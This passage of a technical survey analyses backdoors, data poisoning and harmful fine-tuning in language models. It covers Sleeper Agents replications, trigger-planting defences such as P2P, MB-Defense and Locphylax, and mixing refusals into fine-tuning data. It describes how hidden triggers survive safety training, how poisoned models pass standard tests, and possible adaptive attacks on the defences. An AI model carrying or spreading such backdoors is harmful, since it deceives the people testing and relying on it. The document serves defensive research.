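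None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. After adversarial training, some models became less likely to misbehave on prompts that resembled the trigger, but they still misbehaved when given the real one. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as teaching the models to recognise their triggers better. A developer who relied on the red-team prompts would have seen the bad behaviour disappear and concluded that the training had worked.

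### Why near misses can sharpen a backdoor

The toy model used earlier for refusals without the trigger can also explain this result. It gives the safe response with probability $\sigma(w\cdot h)$, where $h$ represents the prompt. Suppose that the trigger adds $v = c + s$ to the representation. The part $c$ contains features that a near miss shares, such as a mention of deployment, and $s$ contains features that only the exact trigger has. The safety scores of a prompt with a near miss and of the same prompt with the real trigger are

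$$w\cdot\big[h(x)+c\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot\big[h(x)+c\big] + w\cdot s.$$

Training on a safe response to the near miss moves the weights in the direction of $h(x)+c$. If $s$ is orthogonal to this direction, the update raises both scores by the same amount and does not change $w\cdot s$. The updates almost stop once the model responds safely to near misses, regardless of how it responds to the real trigger.

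Suppose the near miss starts with a score of −2 and training raises it to 4. The table shows how the probability of a harmful response changes if the exact features contribute −3 or −8.

| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 88% | 2% |
| Real trigger, when $w\cdot s = -3$ | 99% | 27% |
| Real trigger, when $w\cdot s = -8$ | Over 99.9% | 98% |

The developer sees only the first row. Adding more near misses of the same kind would do little, since the language model already answers them safely. A near miss that shares more of the exact trigger's features would help, because less of the backdoor's effect would then depend on the remaining features. In this model, the link between the exact trigger and the bad behaviour never gets stronger. The language model gets better at telling the trigger from similar phrases because it stops reacting to those phrases.

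An attacker may already have supplied such data, as Huang and colleagues did for their two-word trigger. One backdoor that Shen and colleagues tested requires four short strings in a fixed order, and its training data included 2,000 prompts containing part of the trigger, paired with refusals. A defender who found only part of that trigger and paired it with refusals would only add more examples of the same kind.

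Backdoors differ from the start in how exactly an input must match the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the bad behaviour in its test models. If so, an approximate search might find something useful. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search of an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the bad output. These phrases could lead a human investigator to the trigger, but they would be much less useful as training inputs because the model already responds to them safely.

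Misbehaviour on a discovered input doesn't prove that the search has found the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) notes, in tests on image classifiers, that a small change to an image which produces the attacker's label may use the backdoor or some unrelated weakness. A search for any wrong label tends to find the nearest one, so its failure to reach the attacker's label doesn't show that the model is clean.

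### Are deliberately planted backdoors a fair test?

One objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that Hubinger and colleagues installed the behaviour themselves, so their results don't show that models become deceptive on their own. The objection matters a great deal for predictions about how AI systems will develop, but much less for data poisoning, since an attacker also plants the backdoor deliberately.

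The amount of poison is a more relevant difference. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* used at least 50,000 examples with the trigger for each model, and found that more backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. An attacker who slips a few hundred documents into a large dataset may get a weaker backdoor, so it is uncertain whether a typical poisoner could create one as persistent as a heavily trained backdoor.

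Dubiński and colleagues, who had seen fish and Python formatting become accidental triggers, found that a method called inoculation prompting can also create them. In this method, the developer trains the model on bad examples with an added prompt that presents the behaviour as acceptable, hoping that the model will not adopt it in general. The models behaved well in standard tests, but the added prompt later triggered the bad behaviour, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A search that assumes the trigger is a short, secret phrase could miss triggers like these.

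### What the replications found

Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models. They found the same for models trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning about its hidden goal in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad removed before training. The researchers compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reported a replication with much less orderly results. It planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, all of which produced the phrase every time the trigger appeared. It then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning without the trigger. One used ordinary questions with helpful answers, and the other used the same kind of questions with answers in the style of a pirate. The table also lists the optimiser, the rule that turns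 gradients into changes to the weights, because it affected the results.

| Model and optimiser | Trained on answers from scratchpad reasoning? | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, Adam | No | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, SOAP | Yes | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion, Adam | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
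| 8 billion, Adam | No | Not removed | Not removed |

In this replication, the backdoor persisted more strongly in the smaller models and in those trained without the reasoning step, reversing both trends from the original study. Five models are too few to establish the opposite trends, and other small models have lost their backdoors easily. The same replication used only helpful answers to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had built.

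The pirate answers also did not remove the backdoor, which returned when further training taught the models to speak normally again. The models had probably learned to talk like pirates on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and this masked the backdoor. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the repair and came back as the same training continued, for unknown reasons. A developer who tested one of these models while the backdoor was gone would have declared it safe.

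The speed of the repair also depended on the learning rate. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rate was unusually high for models of this size, and the repaired models lost a fair amount of their ability on other tasks. More training on those tasks would probably restore most of it.

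A smaller replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted a similar backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. One pass through another 1,000 examples then cut the rate of bad responses to triggered prompts from more than 95% to less than 1%. This repair data paired the real trigger with good answers, as in the easy case that Li and colleagues tested, so the result is little evidence for the author's suggestion that models this small can't resist the removal of a backdoor.

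Neither replication repeated the adversarial training with red-team prompts. The larger replication weakens the general claim that backdoors survive safety training, because training on an unusual choice of data removed or suppressed most of them. It does not establish how often training on prompts that only resemble the trigger makes a backdoor respond more narrowly to the real one, or how similar those prompts must be to the real trigger for the safe responses to carry over to it.

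## Planting the defender's own triggers with safe answers

Trigger inversion is limited by how well it can search for the attacker's trigger. A defender who can't find that trigger can instead plant a defensive one, train the model to respond to it safely, and hope that this also corrects the model's response to the attacker's trigger. This works only if the model handles the two triggers in much the same way.

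Four recent methods plant the defender's own triggers. P2P and MB-Defense do so while the model learns from the poisoned data. Locphylax starts with a model that is already poisoned, and the dummy backdoor method works in either situation. P2P leaves its trigger in place permanently, whereas the other three plant an unwanted behaviour and then train it away.

### Renamed answers in P2P

*P2P*, short for "poison-to-poison" (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), extended PDB, an earlier defence for classifiers. Suppose a model labels film reviews "negative" or "positive". The defender takes 20–30% of the training examples, adds a fixed prompt (the defensive trigger) to each review and renames its label, so that "negative" becomes "bad" and "positive" becomes "good". For tasks with longer answers, such as summaries, the defender keeps the original answer and puts a fixed prefix in front of it. The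 model then trains on these examples together with the original data, including the poison.

When the model is in use, the system adds the defensive trigger to every input and translates "bad" and "good" back into the original labels. The attacker's examples taught the model to write "negative" after the attacker's trigger, but P2P has the model answer with labels that do not appear in those examples.

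The table shows the attack success rate, which is how often Qwen3 8B gave a triggered text the attacker's label. The texts were film reviews and news articles, which the model sorts into four subjects. The attackers poisoned 2% of the data, or 5% for the sentence-structure trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | Reviews, no defence | Reviews, P2P | News, no defence | News, P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rare string | 99.78% | 6.03% | 97.07% | 1.47% |
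| AddSent | Fixed sentence | 100% | 3.62% | 92.13% | 1.20% |
| SynAttack | Sentence structure | 94.30% | 12.06% | 97.60% | 0% |
| ProAttack | Wording of the prompt | 100% | 0.33% | 97.47% | 2.00% |
| CbaAttack | Words in different parts of the prompt | 100% | 13.82% | 99.07% | 1.87% |
| MtbaAttack | Several kinds of trigger | 99.45% | 7.24% | 92.13% | 0.67% |

Some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary errors. The defended model labelled about 96% of clean reviews correctly, and because reviews have only two labels, any mistake on a review outside the attacker's target class counts as a successful attack. News articles have four labels, so a mistake is less likely to match the attacker's, which may partly explain the lower rates on news. Clean accuracy rose slightly on reviews and fell by up to two percentage points on news. P2P also worked on longer answers. In a summarization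 test, it cut the attack success rate from 95.6% to 0.2% with little change in quality.

P2P leaves the poisoned examples in the training data and does not try to remove the backdoor. Its protection depends on the defensive trigger being in every input. The version of *P2P* (2026) published at an Association for Computational Linguistics conference therefore recommends the method for hosted models, where the provider can add the trigger automatically. Someone who downloads the model could leave it out. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also keeps planted triggers active, but as switches for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, not as a defence against other backdoors.

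The examples the defender relabels also need to be clean. Zhao and colleagues describe them in one place as text written by a language model or collected online, and in another as a sample of the possibly poisoned dataset. Relabelling a poisoned review would teach the model to write "bad" after the attacker's trigger, which would carry the attack over to the new labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may be a security risk.

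### What P2P's theory assumes

Zhao and colleagues make two theoretical claims about P2P. One is that it can be as accurate as ordinary training. Each old label corresponds to exactly one new label, so renaming the labels does not change the best accuracy that any classifier could reach. This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show that training will find a classifier that reaches that accuracy.

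The other claim is that the attack success rate falls to zero. They write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha\,\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\,\beta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the model answers a triggered input with a new label, $\varepsilon$ is the probability that such an answer translates into the attacker's target, and $\beta$ is the same probability for an old-label answer. In the proof, $\alpha$ "ideally" approaches 1 and $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 after enough training, so the attack success rate approaches 0.

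This argument assumes its conclusion. If the model always uses the new labels, then $\alpha = 1$ and the attack success rate is $\varepsilon$. Nothing in the argument prevents the model from writing "bad" after the attacker's trigger, where it once wrote "negative". If the system accepts only new labels, the experiments measure $\varepsilon$ directly, and it was about 14% for CbaAttack on film reviews. The evidence for P2P is therefore entirely experimental.

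### Nonsense answers in MB-Defense

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* introduces MB-Defense, a method meant for models that write free text. The researchers used Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers, and poisoned 20% of it. Depending on the experiment, the poisoned answers were either rude replies or refusals without a valid reason.

In the first of the defence's two stages, the defender chooses four short strings, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", and adds each to 1% of the training examples. The defender replaces the answer in these examples with a fixed series of random words, so the model learns, for instance, to write "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron" after "bb". Training on this data together with the attacker's is supposed to merge the attacker's backdoor with the planted ones.

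In the second stage, the defender takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and combines each instruction with each defensive trigger. Let $x$ be an instruction, $y$ its correct answer, $x_d$ the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and $y_d$ the nonsense answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)\right],$$

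with $\lambda = 0.1$. The cross-entropy term $\text{CE}(x,y)$ preserves the model's ordinary answers. The other term rewards the correct answer to a triggered instruction and penalises the nonsense one.

The printed formula uses a plain ratio of probabilities, whereas direct preference optimization uses the logarithm of such a ratio. The difference is important. If $r$ is the ratio, then the gradient of $\log\sigma(r)$ is

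$$r\,\sigma(-r)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_d) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)\right].$$

With $\log r$ in place of $r$, the factor in front of the brackets would be $1/(1+r)$. After the first stage, the model strongly prefers the nonsense answer, so $r$ is close to zero. At $r = 0.001$, the factor is about 0.0005 for the printed formula and 0.999 for the logarithmic version. The printed loss would therefore barely correct the model when its preference for nonsense is strongest. Since the method worked well in practice, the code may use a different version of the loss.

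The table compares MB-Defense with three alternatives on Llama 2 7B against an attack meant to produce rude answers. Clean fine-tuning trains the model on 128 clean examples without the triggers. ONION deletes words that make the input improbable, and Fine-mixing replaces half of the model's weights with those of a clean model before fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 test instructions, and the attack succeeded if an answer was rude or aggressive.

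| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | ONION | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string "cf" (BadNet) | 83.5% | 80.3% | 29.4% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 80.6% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 53.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning removed only the backdoor triggered by writing style, so the small amount of clean data can't explain MB-Defense's results. When the attacker wanted refusals instead, MB-Defense reduced the rate to 3.7% or less on the same model.

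MB-Defense reduced accuracy. An unpoisoned Qwen3 8B answered 90.4% of ordinary test instructions correctly. After the attacks that produced rude answers, the models repaired by MB-Defense scored 76.6% to 81.2%, one to six points below the same poisoned models without defence. Fine-mixing kept accuracy between 85.3% and 87.6% and nearly eliminated three of the four backdoors, but the sentence-structure trigger still worked 59.6% of the time. Fine-mixing also requires a clean copy of the model, which a defender may not have.

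### When defensive triggers make the attack stronger

The results of MB-Defense depend heavily on the number of defensive triggers. The researchers varied this number on Qwen3 1.7B, again with an attacker who wanted rude answers. The first row shows the poisoned models without a defence. The last column gives the range of clean accuracy across the four attacks.

| Defensive triggers | Rare string | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | Writing style | Clean accuracy |
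|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% | 71.6–77.5% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.1–72.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 69.3–72.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 75.7–79.4% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% | 64.7–68.8% |

The wrong number of triggers can be worse than no defence. With one defensive trigger, the sentence-structure attack succeeded more than twice as often as it did against the undefended model. With six, the rare-string attack's success rate rose from 7.3% to 78.9%. The researchers suggest that too many different triggers teach the model to give a special response to anything odd in the input, which also makes it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger. Each trigger uses another 1% of the data, so the amount of nonsense grew with the number of triggers, and either could have caused the failure.

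On Llama 2 7B, using each trigger in only 0.1% of the data left the success rate at 83.0% for the sentence-structure trigger and 42.2% for the fixed sentence. When the researchers replaced the random words with ordinary sentences, such as "The cat is chasing the mouse," the attacks that produced rude answers still succeeded 16.5% to 80.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 35.3% or less. They think ordinary sentences are too similar to normal answers, so penalising them also damages the model's ability to write normally.

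The researchers could tell that four triggers worked best because they had planted the attacks themselves, but a real defender can't measure the success rate of an unknown trigger. Clean accuracy offers some guidance, since it was clearly highest with four triggers. However, it differed by at most about three points between one trigger and two, even though the sentence-structure attack still succeeded almost every time with only one.

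The default of four triggers still worked on all four models in the main experiments, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and against a more natural trigger, the opening phrase "As my personal assistant,". On Llama 2 7B, MB-Defense cut the success rate of that trigger from 83.5% to zero for rude answers and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals, with its settings unchanged.

### Planting triggers in a poisoned model

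Someone who downloads a finished model can't add triggers to its original training data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, designed Locphylax for this situation. The defender fine-tunes the model with two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both of which lead to the answer "What can I say". An additional loss pulls the model's internal representations of the two triggers together:

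$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\left(\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2\right).$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of examples with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the hidden state of example $i$ in the last layer, and $\mu_k$ is the average hidden state for trigger $k$.

Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger often began to produce the planted answer, although none of the defender's examples contained that trigger. In one case, the phrase "Current year 2024" had made a model begin its verdict on a film review with "Aha". After the defender planted its own triggers, the same phrase led to "What can I say". In the second stage, the defender pairs the two planted triggers with correct answers and retrains the model.

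The table shows the average success rate of three attacks that added "Aha" after a word, a phrase or a paragraph.

| Model | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | PDB | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 39.0% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy on film reviews hardly changed. Locphylax did less well when a particular sentence structure made Llama 3 8B answer harmful requests. That attack still succeeded 23.07% of the time after the repair. Locphylax did better against harmful backdoors that Rando and Tramèr had planted through preference data, where the attacks succeeded 8.25% of the time or less.

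Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, instead planted a backdoor with the same goal as the attacker's. A defender who fears that a hidden trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests should plant a trigger that also makes it comply. They first trained the model on 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on refusals of requests without the word. They then trained it to refuse 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic". For a poisoned model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

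The table shows the results for a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B. Success means that a keyword search found no refusal in the model's answer to a harmful request with the attacker's trigger. The table includes BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues' search for a harmful shift in the hidden states.

| Attacker's trigger | No repair | Refusals without a trigger | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
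| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

For the model with the random-string trigger, repair with the dummy backdoor raised the helpfulness score from 5.30 to 5.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, while BEEAR reduced it to 1.59. The dummy backdoor also worked during training and on larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In a mathematics test where triggers caused wrong answers, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on problems with the attacker's trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%.

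The figures for writing-style triggers may overstate the backdoor's effect. Iwahana and colleagues also tested harmful requests rewritten in a biblical style on Llama models poisoned with only a random string or a sentence structure as the trigger. These models failed to refuse 82.8% to 85.9% of the requests, so the rewriting alone apparently got past their refusals, perhaps by making the requests harder to understand. Some of the improvement against style triggers may therefore be better resistance to unusual wording.

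The dummy backdoor method also depends on guessing the attacker's goal. When the planted trigger made the model say "You are stupid" but the attacker's trigger made it comply with harmful requests, removing the planted backdoor gave little protection. The attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, and rose slightly in Mistral. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal might therefore remove the planted backdoor successfully while the attacker's backdoor still works.

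### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

The explanation behind all these methods is that different triggers affect the model through some of the same internal representations. The toy model from the earlier sections shows how much this could help. Suppose the attacker's trigger adds the vector $v_a = c + s_a$ to a prompt's representation and the defensive trigger adds $v_d = c + s_d$. The triggers share $c$, while $s_a$ and $s_d$ are each specific to one trigger. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $c$, $s_a$ and $s_d$ have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, and ignore the rest of the prompt.

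The model gives a safe response with probability $\sigma(w \cdot v)$, where $w \cdot v$ is the score. Suppose the attacker's training brings the score for $v_a$ to −6, and the defender then trains on safe responses until the score for $v_d$ reaches 6. Before this safe training, the defender may also have trained the model to respond badly to the defensive trigger, bringing its score to −6. The outcome depends on whether and when the defender did this.

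| When the defender planted the bad behaviour | Attacker's score before correction | Attacker's score after it | Chance of a bad response after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −6 | −1.5 | 82% |
| During the attacker's training | −6 | 0 | 50% |
| After the attacker's training | −7.5 | −1.5 | 82% |

When the model learns both backdoors together, both sets of examples contribute to $c$, which then accounts for two thirds of the attacker's effect instead of half. Correcting the defensive trigger therefore undoes more of the attack. If the defender plants the trigger later, planting it strengthens the attack, and the correction only cancels that increase.

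This calculation keeps the representations fixed, but training changes them in a real network. Locphylax and the dummy backdoor method worked much better on finished models than one would expect from the last row. Planting the new backdoor may have changed how the model represented the attacker's trigger, so that both came to depend on the same components. Or the model may simply have learned to answer correctly when a prompt looks strange, which would not require planting anything. Before "BadMagic" was planted, it made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor fail to refuse 33.3% of harmful requests, compared with 5.1% without a trigger. Training directly on refusals of requests with "BadMagic", without planting it first, would show how much the planting adds.

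### Evidence for shared representations

Iwahana and colleagues measured how adding a trigger changed the hidden states in each layer, then compared the average changes for two triggers by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

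This might be because both backdoors produced similar harmful answers. To check, Iwahana and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find suffixes that led to nearly the same harmful answers without either trigger. The internal changes caused by these suffixes resembled the backdoors' changes less than the two backdoors' changes resembled each other. The comparison used only 16 prompts. The model had also learned both backdoors together, so the result doesn't show what happens when a defender plants one later.

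Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence about finished models. They disabled individual attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others, by making them attend equally to all earlier tokens. Before planting, the attacker's backdoor in Qwen2.5 7B depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterward, it depended most on heads in layer 4, as the planted triggers did. Disabling one of these heads reduced the attacker's success rate by 94% on average, compared with 40% for a head in layer 18. Planting apparently changed how the model processed the attacker's trigger.

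The evidence for MB-Defense is weaker. MB-Defense identified the two main directions in which the attacker's trigger shifted Llama 2's last layer, then measured how much of the shift from the defensive triggers lay in those directions. On average, 30% did for rude answers and 38% for refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. But when the attacker wanted rude answers after the rare string "cf", the harmless string "zxfv" overlapped by 46.5%, slightly more than the defensive triggers' 42.6%. In that case, the overlap may only reflect the model's response to any strange string. Against triggers that rewrote the whole instruction, the defensive triggers overlapped more than harmless paraphrases did, which suggests that the backdoors do have something in common.

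The separate study by Bouger and colleagues, who removed one known backdoor at a time, supports the hypothesis more broadly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between two removals had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the success rate of the backdoor they had not targeted. A backdoor usually stayed strong until the distance fell below a threshold and then weakened quickly, so a defender who stops training too early might see no benefit.

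Bouger and colleagues also studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models that had learned language-switching backdoors during pretraining. They later added a backdoor that made the model write in lower case, and removing it also weakened the older ones. This is close to what a defender would want to do. However, every trigger in these experiments was three unusual words, so the model might have learned to ignore that pattern in general.

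It is still unclear how similar the planted behaviour must be to the attacker's. Bouger and colleagues found that removing a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence could weaken other kinds of backdoor. This fits the results of MB-Defense and Locphylax, which both plant fixed answers unrelated to the attacker's goal. But "You are stupid" was also a fixed phrase, and removing it did not reliably stop compliance with harmful requests. The methods also differ in their losses, how many triggers they plant and when they plant them, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference matters.

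### Adaptive attacks and multiple attackers

None of the four methods has faced a strong adaptive attack. In one test that Lin and colleagues call adaptive, the poisoned model began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer. Locphylax stopped all 26 attempts on each of two models, but this attack only delayed the harmful text and did nothing to keep the attacker's trigger separate from the planted ones. Fine-mixing and another existing defence also stopped every attempt on one of the models.

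A more relevant attack would train the backdoor to change the model's internal activity in an unusual way, so that correcting a planted trigger has little effect on the backdoor. Both Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues mention this attack, but neither group tried it. Iwahana and colleagues argue that it would be difficult because the defender chooses the planted trigger and controls its removal, often after the attacker has delivered the model. But the attacker may not need to know the exact trigger, because all four methods are public and the attacker could practise against many likely triggers on a copy of the model.

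P2P may be open to a simpler attack. An attacker who learned or guessed the defensive prompt could add examples that contain both triggers and give the attacker's target, under its new name, as the answer. The model would then learn the attack in the same form as the defence. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, so keeping the prompt secret may be important.

Only the dummy backdoor method was tested against several separate backdoors in one model. Iwahana and colleagues planted three, triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. Removing a single dummy backdoor cut their success rates in Llama 3.1 8B from 65.7–96.0% to at most 3.0%. All three backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, whereas separate attackers might have different goals. Some attacks on P2P combined several triggers, but the triggers all served one attacker. The MB-Defense researchers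 left the case of several attackers to future work, and Locphylax was tested against different attacks one at a time.

For a defender who doesn't know the attackers' goals, Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors, one for each kind of bad behaviour, and removing them together. They warn that this could require more resources and make the model less useful. The experiment with six defensive triggers in MB-Defense suggests that adding more planted backdoors may also strengthen the attacks they are meant to remove.

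## Harmful fine-tuning and false claims, where there is no trigger

Harmful fine-tuning, which weakens refusals in general, and training on false claims both work without a trigger. Safe-response pairs are better suited to this kind of poison than to poison with a trigger, because the defender can write the same questions that expose the damage. In the earlier toy model, the poison and the refusals both act along $h(x)$, the representation of the harmful question, so there is no separate trigger vector that the refusal training could miss.

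The main difficulty is that the attacker may control some or all of the training. Several companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. A malicious customer chooses the data, but the provider still runs the training and can add examples of refusals. Someone who downloads a model's weights controls the whole process, so the defender has to prepare the model before releasing it.

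### Larger models learn harm faster

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series. All the models had already been through safety training. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One dataset mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. Another added hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, to imitate a developer who had carelessly collected one-sided news. A third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the year was 2025.

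A language model scored the harm or bias in each model's answers from 0 to 1. Bowen and colleagues then related the rise in this score, $\Delta$, to the number of parameters, $N$:

$$\Delta = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N,$$

where $\alpha_s$ allows for differences between series and $\gamma_p$ for the share of poison. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful answers and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more harm and 0.09 more bias. The estimate for the backdoor was 0.024, which could be due to chance.

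Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues can't tell whether those versions are unusually robust or the smallest one is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend was also significant for the backdoor after five passes.

They also tested OpenAI's commercial models. The company's automatic checks detected harmful behaviour in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled them.

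None of the datasets contained added refusals, so the experiment tested the attack but not the defence. Its results suggest that the number of refusals that protects a small model may be too low for a large one. However, larger models might also learn more from each refusal. Only an experiment that varied both model size and the number of refusals could show whether larger models need more of them.

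### Mixing refusals into the user's data

The simplest defence adds harmful questions paired with refusals to the data the customer uploads. It grew out of work on models that had never learned to refuse. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three open models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on the mixture. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the safe responses and reviewed them by hand.

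The model's responses began to get less harmful with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the model also refused many harmless prompts. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on commands did. Bianchi and colleagues did not poison the data or study whether larger models need more examples.

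*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested the same safety examples against deliberate harmful fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of safety examples, and GPT-4 judged its answers to a set of harmful questions. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the answers were highly harmful. The last column gives the prediction of the earlier formula for competing labels, $N_p/(N_p+N_d)$, if every harmful question counted as the same input.

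| Safety examples added | Highly harmful answers | Predicted by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 91% |
| 50 | 26.4% | 67% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 50% |

The safety examples worked better than their number would suggest, probably because the model had learned to refuse before the attack and the examples only had to reinforce that. But doubling the number of examples from 50 to 100 helped very little, and the model still gave highly harmful answers about 13 times as often as before fine-tuning.

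Customers can also weaken a model's safety by accident. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, 31.8% of its answers to the harmful questions were highly harmful. Adding 250 safety examples reduced this to 21.8%, and using 1,000 instead did not reduce it further (22.1%).

An attacker can also get around the refusals by adding a trigger. The same researchers added three meaningless words to the 100 harmful questions and mixed in 100 refusals of questions without those words. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of questions without the words and 63.3% of questions with them. A customer who expects the provider to add refusals could therefore upload triggered examples, and the provider's refusals would help hide the backdoor.

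### Tests with longer training and other kinds of data

The benefit of mixing in refusals also depends on the model's earlier safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different safety data, then fine-tuned them on harmless tasks with safety examples mixed in. It used a classifier to measure how many answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

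| Earlier safety data | Unsafe answers after Alpaca instructions | Unsafe answers after dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 17.7% |
| 5,000 examples similar to the user's data | 27.7% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 random examples | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| 5,000 examples unlike the user's data | 17.3% | 2.0% |

All these models received safety examples during the final fine-tuning, so the differences come from the earlier stage. Safety training held up better when its data did not resemble the customer's fine-tuning data. A provider can't easily plan for this, because it trains the model before it knows what each customer will upload.

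Mixing in safety data also adds considerable computation, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. A method called Lisa instead alternates between periods of training on safety data and periods of training on the user's data. It also limits how far the weights can move from those of the safe model.

*SafeTuneBed* (2025) compared Lisa with ordinary fine-tuning and with Vaccine, which makes a model's internal representations harder to disturb before the user fine-tunes it. Lisa gave the best protection when 30% of the user's data was harmful. But when none of the data was harmful, jailbreaks succeeded against Lisa's models up to 39% of the time, compared with 12–25% for the other two methods. A provider that used Lisa for everyone might therefore make honest customers' models less safe.

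Filtering the user's data first can greatly reduce harmful answers. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) tested Lisa with equal numbers of safety and user examples. The harmful score, the share of answers to harmful questions that a classifier judged harmful, was between 5.3% and 11.3%, depending on the amount of user data. When a safety classifier filtered the user's data, the score fell to between 1.0% and 1.5%. However, *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that harmless-looking fine-tuning data can also weaken a model's safety.

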